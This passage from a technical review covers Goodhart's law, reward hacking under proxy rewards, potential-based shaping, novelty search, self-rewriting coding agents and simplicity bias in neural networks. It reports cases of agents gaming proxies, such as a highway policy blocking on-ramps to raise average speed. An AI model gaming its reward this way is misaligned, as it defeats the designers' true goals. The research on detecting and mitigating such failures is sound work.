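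The early results assumed that errors are independent of the goal, but real errors often depend on it. Majka and El-Mhamdi dropped that assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025). They found that dependence does not change the nature of the effect when extreme values are rare in both the goal and the error, and they gave an example of over-optimisation when only the errors have a heavy tail.

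Goodhart's law can also arise in reinforcement learning without random error, from the limits on what a policy can do. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) represents each policy by its visit counts. The possible counts form a region with flat sides, and training moves through it in the direction that raises the proxy fastest.

A made-up triangular region shows how the proxy can mislead training at the region's boundary. Let the counts be a point (x, y) with x and y at least 0 and 2x + y at most 3. The true reward is x and the proxy is x + y, so their directions are 45 degrees apart. Training starts at (0.2, 0.2) and moves diagonally to (1, 1), raising both. This point is on the sloping side, so training can raise the proxy further only by moving along that side towards (0, 3). As it does, the proxy rises from 2 to 3 while the true reward falls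 from 1 to 0, below its starting value of 0.2.

Karwowski and colleagues derived a stopping rule from this geometry. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ, training should stop when the proxy gain per unit of distance drops below sin θ times the length of the proxy's reward vector. In the triangle, that threshold is 1. The gain is 1.41 on the first stretch and 0.45 on the second, so the rule stops training at (1, 1). The best policy is at (1.5, 0), so stopping gives up a third of the attainable true reward, but continuing would lose all of it.

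They also bounded this kind of regret, the shortfall from the best possible true reward. With both reward vectors scaled to length 1, the regret is at most the diameter of the region minus the distance travelled times cos θ. This bound can be very loose. For the stopped policy in the triangle, it is about 2.6, while the actual regret is 0.5.

In experiments on small artificial environments, true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. The stopping rule prevented every such fall but lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. Karwowski and colleagues generated the reward functions at random, so the 19.3% is not an estimate of how often carefully designed proxies fail. The rule also needs a reliable limit on θ, which a designer can check only with some access to the true reward.

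### Accurate on the data, wrong after training

Developers often learn a proxy from examples. They collect outputs from an initial policy, have people judge them, fit a reward model to the judgements, and train the policy to score well on it. The fitting error measures accuracy on the initial policy's outputs. Karwowski and colleagues point out that optimising the policy changes those outputs, so a reward model that was accurate on its training data may still lead to undesirable behaviour.

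How far the outputs shift is easy to calculate in one common setup, where the policy pays a penalty for departing from a reference policy. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The best policy then gives each output x a probability proportional to

π_ref(x) · exp(r(x)/β),

where r is the learned reward. An error of 14β in one output's favour multiplies its weight by about 1.2 million. Such an error on a one-in-a-million output has almost no effect on the average fitting error, but can make that output one of the most common after training. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) therefore weights prediction errors by this exponential factor in order to bound the regret of the trained policy.

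Another response is to refit the reward model as the policy changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reweights the original judgements towards outputs that the current policy produces. Periodic refitting clearly improved results on summarisation and chatbot tasks. But reweighting cannot supply judgements of outputs that the initial policy never produced.

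Even with a correct reward, a policy can learn a simpler proxy goal if situations where the two conflict are rare in training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that such a policy can be nearly optimal on average in training and still follow the proxy when those situations become common. Training to minimize worst-case regret rules this out, because a rare situation then counts as much as a frequent one.

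### Staying close to where the proxy works

If a proxy is reliable only on familiar behaviour, limiting how far the policy moves from that behaviour should limit the harm. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) turned this idea into a definition of reward hacking and a guarantee. Under the definition, the proxy must have a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that a base policy visits, and reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for that proxy achieves less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that this definition is less strict than Skalse and colleagues'.

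On a simulated highway, for example, higher average speed correlates with shorter journeys under normal driving. A policy trained to maximise average speed parked cars on the on-ramps, which kept the highway clear but left the drivers behind them waiting indefinitely. Human drivers almost never do this, so the correlation under normal driving gave no information about how it would affect journey times.

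The guarantee compares a new policy with the base policy:

(true gain)/σ_R ≥ (1/r) · [(proxy gain)/σ_P − √((1 − r²) · χ²)],

where σ_R and σ_P are the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards under the base policy. The chi-squared divergence χ² measures how far the new policy has moved. To calculate it, take the ratio of new to old frequency for each state and action, average it over what the new policy does, and subtract 1.

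To test the bound on Goldberg's function, suppose the base policy picks one of the eight strings at random, for an average fitness of 15, and the new policy always picks 000. The new policy picks that string eight times as often, so χ² is 7. For the proxy with single bits and pairs, the bound guarantees a true gain of at least 8.1, and the actual gain is 13. This counts as a success by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, although the policy has missed the optimum and Skalse and colleagues would call the proxy hackable. For the single-bit proxy, the bound is negative and so does not guarantee a gain, even though the policy and its actual gain are the same.

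Maximising the right-hand side means maximising the proxy minus a penalty of σ_P√(1 − r²) times the square root of χ². Developers of language models usually apply a KL penalty to individual action choices instead. Laidlaw and colleagues argue for replacing KL with χ², because the KL penalty grows only with the logarithm of the frequency ratio and so restrains rare behaviour weakly. They also argue for penalising changes in the states a policy reaches as well as its actions, because small changes in action can add up, as when a controller gives a diabetic patient slightly too little insulin at every step. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better.

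| Policy | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic control | Glucose control (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| Proxy, χ² penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| Trained on true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

Both penalties prevented most of the damage, and the χ² version also clearly improved on the base policy for glucose. In pandemic control, the χ² version achieved only a small part of the possible gain. The table shows each method at the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, which a designer without access to that reward would find harder to identify. The theoretical strength depends on r, which is also unknown unless someone can measure the true reward on a sample of the base policy's behaviour. *Robust Optimization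 for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same framework.

### Adding guidance without moving the optimum

A penalty for moving away makes a bad proxy less harmful. Reward shaping addresses the opposite problem, where the reward has the right optimum but gives too little guidance. It adds a bonus for progress, but a badly designed bonus can create a new optimum. For example, an agent that earns a point for each step towards a goal and loses nothing for stepping back can collect points forever by walking back and forth.

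Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. The designer chooses any function Φ, called a potential, that assigns a number to each state. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns an additional reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 1, a loop through states A, B and C earns

[Φ(B) − Φ(A)] + [Φ(C) − Φ(B)] + [Φ(A) − Φ(C)] = 0.

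Without discounting, each state's potential is added on arrival and subtracted on departure, so a loop adds no net bonus. With discounting, the bonuses over a path of T steps add up to γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the potential is zero wherever an episode can end, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends only on the starting state. Every policy's expected return from that state therefore changes by the same amount, and the best policy is unchanged. Ng and colleagues also proved that no other form of bonus guarantees this in every environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) later characterised the full set of reward transformations that preserve the optimal policies of a given task.

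This guarantee holds even when the potential is a poor guide. Suppose a goal lies four cells east of an agent, behind a U-shaped wall that opens to the west, and the only way round begins with two steps west. Let Φ be minus the straight-line distance to the goal and γ = 1. Three steps east into the dead end earn +3, while the first two steps of the correct route earn −2. The bonuses over any complete route add up to +4, so the route round the wall remains optimal. But an agent in the dead end loses reward with every step out, and until it has reached the goal, it has no evidence that the loss is worthwhile. The shaped reward is therefore a deceptive objective, which the theorem does not rule out.

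Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* explains why such misdirection can be temporary. For several standard algorithms, adding the bonus has the same effect on learning as adding Φ to the agent's initial estimates of how much reward each action will bring. A bad potential is then a bad first guess, which experience can correct if the agent keeps trying the actions that the guess undervalues.

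In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) show experimentally how much the choice of potential matters. Their agent had to find the single gap in a line of lava on a small grid. It could see only the cells nearby, and stepping into the lava ended the episode. They ran ten agents for each kind of reward. The success score in the table is the average success rate over training.

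| Reward | Success score | Early episodes ending in lava |
|---|---|---|
| Goal only | 0.56 | 23% |
| Goal plus straight-line potential | 0.45 | 53% |
| Goal plus shortest-path potential | 0.84 | 29% |

The shortest-path potential accounts for the lava and leads through the gap. The straight-line potential gave no detectable benefit and more than doubled early deaths. The deaths rose because the potential was zero at the end of an episode and negative elsewhere, so jumping into lava halfway to the goal earned an immediate bonus of 0.5, while the best step forward earned about 0.12. Over a whole episode, dying and reaching the goal earn the same total bonus, so the lava is never the optimal choice, but an untrained agent has little information besides the immediate bonus.

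Shaping with a correct potential can also fail. On an easier task with an ordinary wall and a narrower field of view, three of the ten agents trained with the shortest-path potential never learned the task, while all ten agents trained without shaping learned it. The failed agents moved in loops. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that the cause was a small bonus that discounting adds for each step spent far from the goal. But two of ten agents still failed after they reversed the bonus's sign, and the cause remains unknown.

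## Experiments with agents: mazes, walking robots and games

Reward shaping adds guidance but keeps the goal in the reward, whereas Lehman and Stanley tested removing the goal altogether. They evolved neural networks to drive a simulated robot through a maze. In some runs a network scored well if its robot finished near the goal, and in others if its robot finished somewhere earlier robots had not.

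The robot has six sensors that measure the distance to obstacles and four that act as a compass towards the goal. The network uses these readings to compute two outputs, one that turns the robot and one that moves it. The NEAT algorithm evolves the networks, starting with small ones and adding neurons and connections over time.

A robot's fitness is a constant minus its straight-line distance from the goal when its time runs out. The mazes have dead ends that lead close to the goal. A robot at the end of one scores well, but its descendants may have to finish further from the goal before any of them can reach it. Lehman and Stanley built a medium maze and a hard one. In the hard maze, the detour passes through areas of much lower fitness.

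### How novelty search works

Novelty search replaces the fitness score and leaves the rest of the algorithm alone. It treats each new network as follows:

1. It runs the robot and records a description of what the robot did. In the maze, this is just the robot's final position.
2. It compares the description with those of the current population and of an archive of earlier robots, and finds the k most similar.
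3. It scores the network by the average distance to those neighbours, ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ), where x is the new behaviour and μ₁ to μ_k are the neighbours. In the maze, dist is the squared straight-line distance.
4. If the score exceeds a threshold, it adds the behaviour to the archive.

The highest-scoring networks then reproduce. Suppose the goal is at (10, 2), behind a wall, and three earlier robots finished in a dead end at (8, 0), (8, 1) and (9, 0). With k = 3, a robot that finishes at (9, 1) has a novelty of (2 + 1 + 1)/3 = 1.3, and one that finishes at (2, 5) has a novelty of (61 + 52 + 74)/3 = 62.3. The second robot scores much higher on novelty, but the first scores higher on fitness because it is 1.4 units from the goal and the second is 8.5 units away.

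Finishing in a dead end scores lower as more robots do it, and the archive keeps scores low for returning to places the search left long ago. The goal is used only in a separate check, which ends the run when a robot finishes within five units of it.

Lehman and Stanley allowed up to 250,000 evaluations per run. As a control, they ran NEAT with random scores. The table shows how many runs solved each maze.

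| Maze | Novelty | Fitness | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | – |

On the medium maze, novelty search needed 18,274 evaluations on average and fitness-based search needed 56,334. Fitness-based search still did much better there than search with random scores, so the distance to the goal gave useful guidance despite the dead ends. On the hard maze, that distance was no more useful than random scores, while novelty search needed 35,109 evaluations on average when it succeeded.

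The last row deserves as much attention as the one above it. With two outer walls gone, a robot can leave the maze and finish anywhere in the empty space outside. Every slightly different heading then gives a new final position, so a network can earn novelty without learning to get round a wall. Novelty search's success rate fell from 97.5% to 5%, which is not significantly better than the 2% for fitness. Its success in the closed maze therefore depended on walls that left the robot few ways to be different. (Fitness did badly with and without the outer walls, so the open maze is no argument for going back to it.)

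### What counts as different

The experimenter has to choose how to describe behaviour, and Lehman and Stanley tried several descriptions in the closed hard maze. Recording the robot's position at 200 moments, or 400 numbers in all, made no significant difference. They had predicted that the search would not get lost among so many possible behaviours, because NEAT tries small networks first and these tend to behave in simple ways. When they recorded only the robot's final square on a four-by-four grid, the search still found solutions but took 117,107 evaluations on average, about three times as many as before. Capping the archive at 250 entries did no harm, and all 40 runs succeeded.

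Novelty search did much worse when it described a robot's behavior only by its final distance from the goal, solving the maze in 11 of 40 runs. This description treats all points on a circle around the goal as the same place. A robot on the correct route can therefore look unoriginal because another robot ended at the same distance in a dead end on the other side of the maze. Novelty search still did better than fitness-based search, which used the same measure but rewarded short distances rather than rare ones. The paper reports three successes for fitness-based search in one place and four in another.

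The result does not depend on NEAT. Lehman and Stanley report that Mouret repeated the maze experiment with an algorithm that lacked NEAT's small starting networks and protection of genetic diversity. Searching for novelty alone found solutions fastest, and combining novelty with fitness gave more exact solutions.

### Walking robots

A maze with dead ends might suit novelty search unusually well, so Lehman and Stanley also tested the method on a standard problem in robot control. A simulated two-legged robot had 15 seconds to walk as far as it could. Its network controlled six joint movements and received only two inputs, which indicated whether each foot was touching the ground.

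Early in the search, every network makes its robot fall over. Fitness is the squared distance travelled, so it favours the robots that fall furthest forward. A robot that swings its legs rhythmically but falls at once scores poorly, even though walking needs a rhythm. Novelty search rewards falling in a new way, and once it has tried the ways to fall, staying upright is one of the few new behaviours left.

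| Result over 50 runs | Novelty | Fitness |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance of the best walker | 4.04 m | 2.88 m |
| Standard deviation | 2.57 m | 1.04 m |
| Longest distance | 13.7 m | 6.8 m |
| Runs that ended without a rhythmic gait | about 20% | more than 40% |

The advantage is statistically significant but much smaller than in the hard maze, and the novelty runs varied a lot. The comparison is also less even than in the main maze experiments, where both scores used only the final position. Here the novelty score used the robot's position at every second, while fitness used only the distance covered. Lehman and Stanley reasonably argue that fitness could not have used the extra information without favouring a particular style of walking, but some of the gain may come from that information rather than from ignoring the goal.

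### The learning-to-learn trap

Risi and colleagues studied a trap that is less obvious than a dead end and appears when evolution has to produce networks that keep learning during their lifetimes. Networks with fixed behavior get a moderate score immediately, while those with a partly evolved ability to learn may score lower than those that can't learn at all.

In an invented example, several robots each make 20 trips down a T-shaped corridor. The reward is at the left end for the first ten trips and at the right end for the last ten. Each robot turns left on its first trip.

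| Robot's rule | Rewards in 20 trips |
|---|---|
| Always turn left | 10 |
| After a reward, switch sides; otherwise stay | 2 |
| After a reward, stay; otherwise switch sides | 19 |

The second robot remembers its last turn and reacts to the outcome, but its reaction is the opposite of the correct one. Reversing that one response would raise its score from 2 to 19. Selection by fitness would probably eliminate the robot before that change occurred, because the robot with the fixed habit scores 10. If the behaviour description is the sequence of turns, novelty search soon stops rewarding robots that always turn left, and the second robot produces a sequence that no fixed habit can.

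Lehman and Stanley cite studies by Risi and colleagues and by Soltoggio and Jones as evidence that rewarding novelty helps to evolve networks that learn. The example suits their argument because the objective, total reward collected, looks sound. It is exactly what the designer wants, and the best learner does get the highest score.

### Was the objective at fault?

Lehman and Stanley attribute the failures of fitness-based search to "the pursuit of the objective itself". Their evidence is that NEAT succeeded when they changed only the score, so the earlier failures do not mean that NEAT cannot evolve a network for the hard maze.

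The maze experiment counts against straight-line distance as a measure of progress, but not against the goal of reaching the exit or against objectives in general. Walking distance through the corridors would serve the same goal and would shrink steadily along the correct route, much like the shortest-path potential that helped Khabibullaev and Dandekar's agents past the lava. Calculating it requires a map, which the maze's designer has, but Lehman and Stanley use the maze as an analogy for ambitious problems for which nobody has a map. They also warn against concluding that novelty search is "better", and suggest using an objective to refine whatever novelty search finds.

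Boldi, Ding and Spector (2023), in *Objectives Are All You Need*, dispute the need to give up the objective. They split it into parts and change how the algorithm chooses parents. In their maze, the score for each time step is the progress towards the goal. They divide the maze into regions and add up the progress in each one separately, so the regional scores still sum to the original objective.

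The algorithm then chooses parents by lexicase selection. For each parent, it shuffles the regional scores. It keeps only the candidates with the best value on the first score, then the best of those on the second, and continues until one candidate is left or the scores run out.

Suppose there are three regions and two robots. One robot runs into a dead end and has regional scores of 6, 0 and 0. The other begins the detour and has −2, 3 and 0. The totals are 6 and 1, so ordinary selection favors the robot in the dead end. Under lexicase selection, the robots tie on the third region, so the winner depends on whether the first or second region comes earlier in the shuffle. The robot on the detour therefore wins half the time, despite its lower total.

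Boldi and colleagues compared this with MAP-Elites, a leading quality-diversity method, which looks for a collection of good and varied solutions. MAP-Elites divides the possible behaviours into cells, keeps the best solution found in each cell and uses these as parents for new ones. With ten runs per method, every method solved the deceptive maze except selection on the single, undivided objective. The versions with several objectives found the best solution sooner than MAP-Elites.

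Another test problem was the knight's tour, in which a chess knight must visit all 64 squares exactly once. The score is the number of squares visited before the first mistake. This score is deceptive because a tour of 63 squares may look nothing like a complete one. Lexicase selection did better with more objectives, and it beat MAP-Elites when the board was split into 16 or 64 parts.

Scoring each region separately uses the robot's position, which is the same information that novelty search uses. Boldi and colleagues also tested a version that splits the objective by time, scoring progress in each stretch of the run separately. This version uses no information about place but was competitive with the regional version on the deceptive maze, which is partial evidence that the method doesn't depend on position. On a second task, where the aim was to reach as many parts of the maze as possible,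 the way they split the score mattered much more.

Hutter and Legg (2006), in *Fitness Uniform Optimization*, had already proposed a smaller change that keeps the objective as a single number. Their algorithm picks a random fitness value between the lowest and highest in the population, then selects the individual whose fitness is nearest. A fitness level is not selected more often because many individuals share it, so those stuck at a local optimum cannot take over the population.

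The method can also strongly favour the best individual when it is rare. Hutter and Legg describe a population of 1,000 with fitness values from 50 to 70, plus one individual at 73. Their scheme picks that individual about 8% of the time. A common alternative, which samples 12 individuals and takes the fittest, picks it about 1% of the time.

One test of the scheme used a deceptive two-dimensional problem whose best solutions fill a tiny square of side δ. Most of the plane scores 3, and the search can reach the square only through points that score 1 or 2. Making δ ten times smaller multiplies the search time by about 10 under this scheme, and by about 100 under the mildest version of the common alternative, which compares two individuals at a time.

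The gains did not extend to every problem. On travelling-salesman problems with random distances, the scheme, without any tuning, matched or beat the alternative at its best setting. On a set-covering problem it needed a large population to perform as well, and on logical satisfiability problems it did badly. There, the population had a wide spread of fitness values, but many members were very poor solutions and the good ones were too similar. Hutter and Legg think that these problems, though difficult, are less deceptive.

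Novelty search, lexicase selection and fitness-uniform selection all stop the candidates with the highest total score from crowding out the others, but only novelty search discards the objective. The maze results therefore support keeping some low-scoring candidates more strongly than they support ignoring the goal. The kind of diversity the search preserves also seems to matter, because NEAT already protects networks with unusual structures and its fitness-based runs still got stuck.

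### Novelty in deep reinforcement learning

The maze controllers were tiny, with a few dozen connections. Conti, Madhavan and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Exploration in Evolution Strategies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied the same idea to networks with more than 160,000 adjustable weights. They used evolution strategies, which add random noise to all the weights many times over, test each altered copy, and shift the weights towards the noise that worked best. This approximates a step along the gradient of the expected score. Their update is

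θ ← θ + (α/nσ) Σ [w fᵢ + (1 − w) Nᵢ] εᵢ,

where θ stands for the weights, εᵢ is the noise in the i-th of n copies, σ is its scale and α is the step size. Each copy's reward fᵢ and novelty Nᵢ are first converted to ranks so that they are comparable. With w = 1 the method follows reward alone, and with w = 0 novelty alone. One version fixes w at 1/2. Another starts at 1, lowers w by 0.05 whenever the best reward has not improved for 50 generations, and raises it again after an improvement.

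Their first task was to make a simulated humanoid walk, with its final position as the behaviour description. They ran it on open ground and then with a three-sided enclosure in front of the starting point, so walking straight ahead led into a trap. The table gives the median reward over ten runs.

| Task | Reward only | Novelty only | Equal mix | Adaptive mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open ground | 8,098.5 | 6,010.5 | 6,756.9 | 7,923.1 |
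| With enclosure | 5.3 | 16.5 | 31.2 | 37.1 |

On open ground, agents trained on reward alone did better than those trained on novelty alone or on an equal mix of the two, and agents trained with the adaptive mix did almost as well. With the enclosure, agents trained on reward alone got stuck in every run. Those trained with the adaptive mix also walked in, but got out as the weight on novelty increased.

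Adding a trap to a familiar task is a good way to show that a trap can cause failure, but two other things also differed. The reward on open ground included terms for posture and energy use, while the task with the enclosure rewarded only forward distance, so the two rows have different scales. The novelty methods also used five separate agents, and Conti and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate the benefit of several agents from that of novelty.

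They then turned to 12 Atari games. In early tests, reward-only evolution strategies had gotten stuck in five of them. The table gives median scores over five runs for those five games. The last column gives scores for DQN, a standard method that learns to predict the future reward of each action.

| Game | Reward only | Novelty only | Equal mix | Adaptive mix | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 871.7 | 805.5 | 876.9 | 906.4 | 10,564 |
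| Freeway | 31.1 | 22.8 | 32.3 | 32.9 | 31 |
| Frostbite | 367.4 | 250.0 | 2,978.6 | 3,785.4 | 1,000 |
| Q\*bert | 1,075.0 | 1,234.1 | 1,400.0 | 1,350.0 | 11,241 |
| Seaquest | 960.0 | 1,044.5 | 2,329.7 | 960.0 | 4,163 |

The equal mix beat reward alone in all five games, but only slightly in Beam Rider and Freeway. Of the other seven, it did worse in six and tied in one. Novelty alone beat reward alone in only 2 of the 12 games.

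Seaquest has the clearest trap. The player controls a submarine that has to surface for air, which means giving up points for a while. Agents trained only on reward dived to the bottom, shot fish and never came up. Agents trained only on novelty learned to surface in every run, and those trained on an equal mix of reward and novelty also learned to shoot well. Agents trained on the adaptive mix stayed stuck because the weighting changed too slowly, and adjusting the weighting every 10 generations fixed this.

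DQN also follows only the reward, yet it scored higher on Seaquest than any of the four evolution strategies, using about a tenth as many frames. It also scored far higher on Beam Rider and Q\*bert. An earlier team that used evolution strategies with other settings had not encountered this trap in Seaquest. Whether the score misled the agent evidently depended on the method and its settings, which is consistent with Lehman and Stanley's definition of deception.

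Conti and colleagues picked five games where their own method got stuck, so the results help show whether novelty frees a stuck search, but not how often searches get stuck. The same is true of the mazes and the enclosure, whose designers put the traps there. These tests also don't show how to find a behaviour description for a new problem. For Atari, the novelty score used the console's internal memory, which records details such as the positions of the player and the enemies. The trained agents played from the screen alone, but their training used this record, and most problems outside a simulator don't provide one.

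All four versions scored zero on one of the 12 games, Montezuma's Revenge. Its rewards are so rare that a beginner almost never sees one, so its signal is closer to uninformative than to deceptive. In 2019, Ecoffet and colleagues introduced Go-Explore for games of this kind. Go-Explore keeps an archive of the distinct situations it has reached, with a way to get back to each. It repeatedly picks one, returns there, and then explores further. Unlike an agent that wanders at random from the start, it doesn't have to repeat every difficult step before it reaches anything new. The original version could return by restoring a saved state of the game, which a physical robot cannot do. A later version trained the agent to make its own way back.

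Work on novelty in reinforcement learning has continued with *Utilizing Novelty-based Evolution Strategies to Train Transformers in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which applies it to transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Researchers have also used the idea of an archive in a different kind of search, in which language models write the candidates.

### Archives of programs written by language models

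Random mutation of computer code mostly produces programs that don't run, but a language model trained on code can suggest sensible changes. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) traces this use of language models to Evolution through Large Models, a 2023 project by Lehman and others. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) combined a language model's suggestions with an archive in a system that rewrites its own code.

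The system starts with an archive containing one coding agent, a program that lets a language model read, edit and run code. At each step it picks an agent from the archive. That agent examines its own results on a coding benchmark, proposes an improvement and edits its own program, while the underlying language model stays fixed. The system tests the new agent and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. Agents with higher scores or fewer offspring are more likely to be picked, but every agent in the archive has some chance.

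Zhang and colleagues ran this for 80 steps on two benchmarks, SWE-bench (problems in existing Python projects) and Polyglot (programming exercises in several languages). They also ran versions with parts removed. The table gives the share of tasks that the best agent solved.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| No archive, always modifies the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
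| Always modifies the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |

Without the archive, the system made almost no progress. This version is a poor test of deception because it did not select agents by score either. It always built on the latest working agent, even if that agent was much worse than the one before, and could not return to earlier ones. The version in the last row is a better comparison because it always built on the best agent, as an ordinary hill climber does. It achieved about two-thirds of the full system's improvement on each benchmark. Building on weaker agents as well might account for the remaining third.

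The history of the best SWE-bench agent fits this explanation. Two of its ancestors, at steps 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. Always building on the highest-scoring agent could have ended this line at either point. Zhang and colleagues call these drops "deceptive dips". How well an agent solves tasks now may be a poor guide to how well its descendants will solve them.

The evidence is thin, however. On Polyglot, the difference between the last row and the full system is 4 tasks out of 50. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, but the paper gives only one figure for each reduced version. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks, so repeating it is slow. Choosing the best of many agents by a noisy score also tends to overstate how good the winner is. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the best agent solved 30.7% of tasks, down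 from 38.0% on the 50 used in the search, while the starting agent's score hardly changed.

Later systems have built on this design. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, described in the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), guides its search by a measure that covers an agent's whole clade (the agent and its descendants), because an agent's own score can be a poor guide to how its descendants will perform. *Hyperagents* (2026) also lets the system rewrite its procedure for making improvements, and again includes a version without the archive for comparison.

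The Darwin Gödel Machine still uses an objective. It favours parents with high benchmark scores and never measures how different one agent's behaviour is from another's. It resembles Hutter and Legg's selection scheme more than novelty search, and it relies on the benchmark being a good measure of what its designers want.

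## Experiments with neural networks: which statistics are learned first

A robot in a dead end can score so well that selection never favours the detour. A network trained on labelled examples could get stuck similarly if learning an easy regularity in the data lowers the loss so far that little training signal remains for learning a harder one. Researchers have measured the order in which networks learn such regularities, and have built datasets in which learning an easy one prevents them from learning a harder one.

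### Means, covariances and higher orders

Suppose an image has three pixels, each bright (+1) or dark (−1), and a network has to sort images into two classes. The classes might differ in any of these ways:

| Difference | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | first pixel bright in 80% of images | first pixel bright in 20% |
| Covariance | first two pixels always match | first two pixels always differ |
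| Third order | product of the three pixels always +1 | product always −1 |

If the classes differ only in covariance, every pixel can be bright half the time in both classes, so no single pixel helps distinguish them. If they differ only at third order, the class is the parity of three pixels, so pairs of pixels don't help either.

Each class of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs has 3,072 means, which together form a blurry average picture. It also has about 4.7 million variances and covariances. Higher-order statistics involve three or more values at once.

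Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2023) conjecture in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* that networks learn to use lower-order statistics of their inputs before higher-order ones. They call this the distributional simplicity bias. It concerns the statistics of the inputs, whereas leap complexity concerns the terms of the target function.

They derived the order for a single neuron by expanding its gradient in powers of the weights. The leading term depends only on the difference between the class means, so the neuron moves in that direction first. Later terms add the covariances and then fourth-order statistics. In their example, the two classes fill two rectangles, and a perfect classifier needs only the vertical coordinate. The class means also differ horizontally, so early training puts weight on a coordinate that the best classifier ignores,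 until the later terms correct this.

### Substitute training data

The derivation does not extend even to two-layer networks, so Refinetti and colleagues tested the conjecture by experiment. They used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and made substitute datasets that share only some of its statistics. They trained copies of a network from the same initial weights, some on the real photographs and some on a substitute, and tested all of them on real photographs. As long as the scores agree, the network trained on real photographs has apparently used only statistics that the substitute shares. The table gives the results for ResNet18, a common image classifier.

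| Substitute | What it preserves | Training steps before the scores part |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws from one bell curve per class | means and covariances | about 50 |
| Images from a generative network for each class | means, covariances and some higher-order structure | about 1,000 |
| Images from a diffusion model | a closer match to the higher-order structure | about 2,000 |

Each step used 128 images, so means and covariances accounted for the network's performance over roughly its first 6,400 images. Four other architectures, including a two-layer network and a vision transformer, showed the same pattern. A ResNet18 pretrained on another image dataset also showed it, which suggests that small random starting weights are not the cause.

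The experiment supports the claim that networks learn means and covariances first better than it supports a strict sequence of third, fourth and fifth order after that. No distribution can match statistics up to third or fourth order without also having higher-order ones, so the last two substitutes differ in how realistic they are rather than by a definite order of statistics.

### Tests during ordinary training

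Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, turned the design round. They trained networks on real images and tested them at intervals on artificial ones. If a network relies only on low-order statistics, it should pass two tests:

- It should correctly classify artificial images that match a class's low-order statistics and are otherwise as random as possible (maximum-entropy images).
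- It should change its answer when someone edits a real image so that its low-order statistics fit another class. A Pekinese dog with the pixel statistics of the goldfish class is still recognisably a dog, but its fur turns reddish.

These tests used several image collections and modern convolutional and transformer architectures, mostly over 65,536 training steps. On CIFAR-10, after about 1,000 steps, one architecture assigned more than 40% of the images with edited means and covariances to the target class. Random guessing would give 10%, and a network unaffected by the edits would give less, because it would assign the images to their original classes. Edits to single-pixel statistics had their greatest effect earlier, at about 500 steps.

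The maximum-entropy images gave the same sequence. Accuracy peaked first on images that matched only single-pixel statistics, then reached a higher peak on images that also matched the covariances. On some datasets, certain networks briefly classified images made of independent random pixels more accurately than real ones.

The networks later lost these abilities, and their accuracy on the artificial images often ended below chance. Training had therefore replaced the early rule rather than just adding to it. This was not a failure, since the networks were never meant to classify coloured noise. The decline was slight on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, where means and covariances are enough to produce recognisable digits.

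### Plateaus before the higher-order direction

After a network learns the covariances of photographs, it still has much to learn. Bardone and Goldt (2024), in *Sliding Down the Stairs*, note that removing higher-order statistics from the CIFAR-10 training data lowers test accuracy by up to 65%. They ask how networks learn these statistics so quickly when theory predicts that learning them should be very slow.

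One experiment used artificial data in which one class is pure noise and the other contains three hidden patterns. The first is always present and shifts the mean. The second appears in a random amount, which changes the covariance. The third appears with a random sign, and the data were adjusted to remove its effect on the covariance. A two-layer network with 128 inputs learned the patterns in that order, with long plateaus during which its test error barely changed. It needed about a million steps to start using the third.

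Bardone and Goldt then made the signs of the second and third patterns always match. The plateaus disappeared, and the network began using the third pattern after about 10,000 steps.

The reason is visible in a single neuron, where α₂ and α₃ measure how closely the weights line up with the second and third patterns. With 128 inputs and random starting weights, both are typically about 0.09. If the patterns are independent, the growth of α₃ depends on cubic terms such as α₃³, which starts at about 0.0007. If they are tied, the growth of α₃ also has a term proportional to α₂, which is more than a hundred times larger at the start and grows quickly. With d inputs, the neuron needs on the order of d³ examples to learn the third pattern in the independent case, but only about d log² d in the tied case with a well-chosen step size. For 128 inputs, ignoring constants, that is roughly two million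 examples compared with three thousand.

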